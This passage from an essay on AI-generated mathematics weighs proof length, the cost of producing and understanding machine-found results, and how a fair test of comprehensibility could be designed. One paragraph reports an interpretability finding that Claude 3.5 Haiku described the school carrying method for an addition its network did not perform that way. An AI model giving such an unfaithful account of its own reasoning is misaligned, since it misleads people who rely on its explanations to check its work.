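The model may only be producing what the checker will accept, since a system rewarded only for Lean's acceptance has no incentive to tidy its proofs. Aryal also measured two sets of AI solutions to competition problems, which are far easier than open research questions. Solutions to the Putnam competition for undergraduates achieved 30 per cent of the available saving and those to the International Mathematical Olympiad achieved 33 per cent, almost the same as OpenAI's research proofs. This suggests that the result reflects how the systems write proofs more than how hard the theorems are. The evidence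 is weak because the competition solutions came from other companies' systems, and only 29 Olympiad proofs were long enough to count and still compiled under the newer version of Lean.

Some of the proofs' length must still come from the difficulty of the theorems. The compression debt study matched theorems by the length of their statements, which is a poor guide to difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, as do thousands of routine lemmas. OpenAI's agents were working on open problems, which people had failed to solve partly because no short proof was easy to find, while the human-led projects mostly translated proofs that mathematicians had already found and cleaned up.

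People can tell bad writing from real difficulty by trying to shorten a proof, since no one can remove length that the theorem requires. According to Aryal, ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of AI proofs on competition problems. Anthropic's team cut the Riemann code by more than 99 per cent, so most of the original length is weak evidence of how hard the theorem is. But nobody knows how much further the code can shrink.

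One hint that earlier, weaker systems wrote shorter proofs is Aryal's observation that more than a third of the proofs from the first language model to prove theorems in Lean were shorter than Mathlib's own. But a weak prover can only succeed where a short proof is within reach, so the count leaves out the theorems it failed to prove, whose proofs might have been very long.

### What a result costs to produce

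OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives roughly $2,000 as the price of all the tokens needed to find the ten solutions, an average of about $200 per result. In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, instead took the company to mean less than $2,000 for each result.

That figure covers only the search for a solution. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Willison points out that OpenAI also didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

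More is known about failures in the October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which would make the cost per full solution about $1,700 to $17,000. The strongest result on the zeta function is an exception, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

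These figures don't show that the price of a result fell between August and October, because the October range for a successful attempt includes the August average and the two sets of problems were different. The number of problems did rise in those two months, from 10 to 372. Over a longer period the price has certainly fallen, since no model could have solved these problems at any price a few years ago.

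The computing costs $200, which is less than a day of a specialist's time in many places. Most of these results therefore already cost more to understand than to produce, and the ratio will keep rising unless explaining results gets cheaper as quickly as proving them does.

The share of results that nobody understands is probably rising too, because nobody initially understands a theorem produced from a single prompt. Tao expects such proofs to accumulate faster than people can digest them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that if the literature is flooded, people are certain to fall behind because their attention is limited.

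"Guarantees" is too strong, because readers can choose which results to study. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) distinguishes problems that have motivated whole fields, such as the Riemann hypothesis, from Erdős problems so obscure that hardly anyone had tried them. If people explained the ten most important results and ignored 300 minor ones, almost all the results would be unexplained, but the loss might be small. Still, ranking results by importance won't be enough to make their number manageable. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics.

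People can also struggle to tell in advance which results are worth understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't simply leave mathematics to a machine and ask it for answers, because without the crucial understanding they can't work out what they need to know. If a theorem answers somebody's question but is left unexplained, people may never think of a better question that its proof might have suggested.

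### What makes understanding cheaper

AI has also become much better at explaining. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and to return to ideas that had sat in notes for years. The models still need considerable supervision. When one produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find flaws in it, then reads it critically. Their objections often save time, but the models' mistakes are not independent, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts.

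dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a gain in productivity of about 50 per cent, although AI can now do in minutes some things that used to take hours. A 50 per cent gain means that the same work takes two-thirds as long. If the parts that AI handles now take almost no time, the remaining parts made up two-thirds of the original work, and a faster prover won't shorten them. Understanding is one of those parts, and dynomight sees it as a limit on how fast a person can do mathematics however good AI gets. The limit may be a long way off, though, because dynomight also thinks that people could go much faster than they do now and still understand the work.

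An explanation can also be easy to follow but wrong. In Anthropic's circuit tracing work, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That method gives the right sum, but the network didn't use it. This matters less for proofs, because a reader can check one without knowing how the model found it.

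People may also learn less when they rely too heavily on AI. Osmani's *comprehension debt* describes an experiment in which programmers who worked with AI help understood less afterwards, with the largest drop in debugging. Those who told the AI to make the code work lost far more understanding than those who asked it questions. The experiment was about programming, but a mathematician who accepts a generated summary of a proof may run the same risk.

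Automatic rewriting shortens proofs most when it changes whole arguments, as ProofOptimizer and Anthropic's team did. *LeanPolish* (2026) makes only small local edits and uses Lean to check that the proof still works. On one collection of AI-written proofs, it removed just 5.5 per cent of the text, excluding comments. Ordinary upkeep is far slower. According to the paper on compression debt, review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few per cent over several years.

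A shorter proof isn't always quicker to understand. For example, the version of the Riemann code meant for readers is the longer one. The number of steps matters less to a reader than how many of them are new, which depends on what the reader already knows and what the library already contains.

Better libraries could therefore save more work than better rewriting. Once a theory is in Mathlib in a general form, later proofs can refer to it by name, and readers who know the theory can skip that part. Most of the Riemann code built tools, many of which Mathlib lacked, so the next proof that needs them could be far shorter, but only if someone makes them available. Asher and Pellegrino found that AI systems marked between 14 and 37 per cent of their results as private, and in two of the four AI-written libraries more than half the text was in results used exactly once.

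### What a fair test would hold fixed

The known cases of people learning something from a model can't show whether more capable models take more work to understand, because researchers mostly publish their successes. Suppose teams give up on any finding that takes more than 500 hours to understand. Four findings would take 100, 300, 400 and 2,000 hours, so teams publish the first three, which average 267 hours. With the next generation of models, every finding takes twice as long. Teams now publish only the first, which takes 200 hours, so the published average falls by a quarter.

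Some of the selection is easy to see. Schut and colleagues showed grandmasters only the few concepts that had passed their filters. The researchers who reverse-engineered modular addition picked a task they already understood completely. Most projects also didn't report how many hours people spent, and they covered subjects as different as chess, proteins and proofs. A backgammon rule from the 1990s was easier to state than AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the program and how much to the game.

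A fair test would vary the strength of the model and keep everything else the same. Researchers could have several generations of models prove the same theorems, then randomly assign the proofs to mathematicians with similar training. They would record how many hours each mathematician needed to be able to reconstruct a proof without notes and adapt it to a slightly different theorem. To learn where the time goes, they could also analyse what the mathematicians say aloud as they read. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes research from the 1980s that used this method with programmers working on unfamiliar software.

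The researchers would need to confirm that the models had found different proofs, not the same proof in different words. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) proposes ways to measure this in Lean, for example by comparing which earlier results each proof depends on. Its main unsolved problem is how to compare a proof that cites a lemma with one that spells the lemma out. The other Lean studies found this same difference between human and AI-written proofs, so for now someone would have to read the proofs to compare their arguments.

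Every theorem in this design has to be easy enough for the weakest model, so the design can't show what happens with findings that only the strongest models can make. To study those, researchers would have to draw a random sample of each generation's new results on the day of release, before anyone knows which ones are easy to explain. They would then follow every result in the sample for the same length of time. If people abandoned a result, the researchers would count it as unfinished rather than drop it from the sample.

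AI assistance needs separate treatment because the assistants improve along with the models that make the discoveries. If every reader uses the same assistant, any change in the hours needed to reconstruct a finding comes from the findings themselves. If readers use the best assistant available when each finding appears, the hours measure how long reconstruction would actually take. The hours could rise with a fixed assistant but stay flat with the best available one, if assistants improve as fast as the findings get harder.
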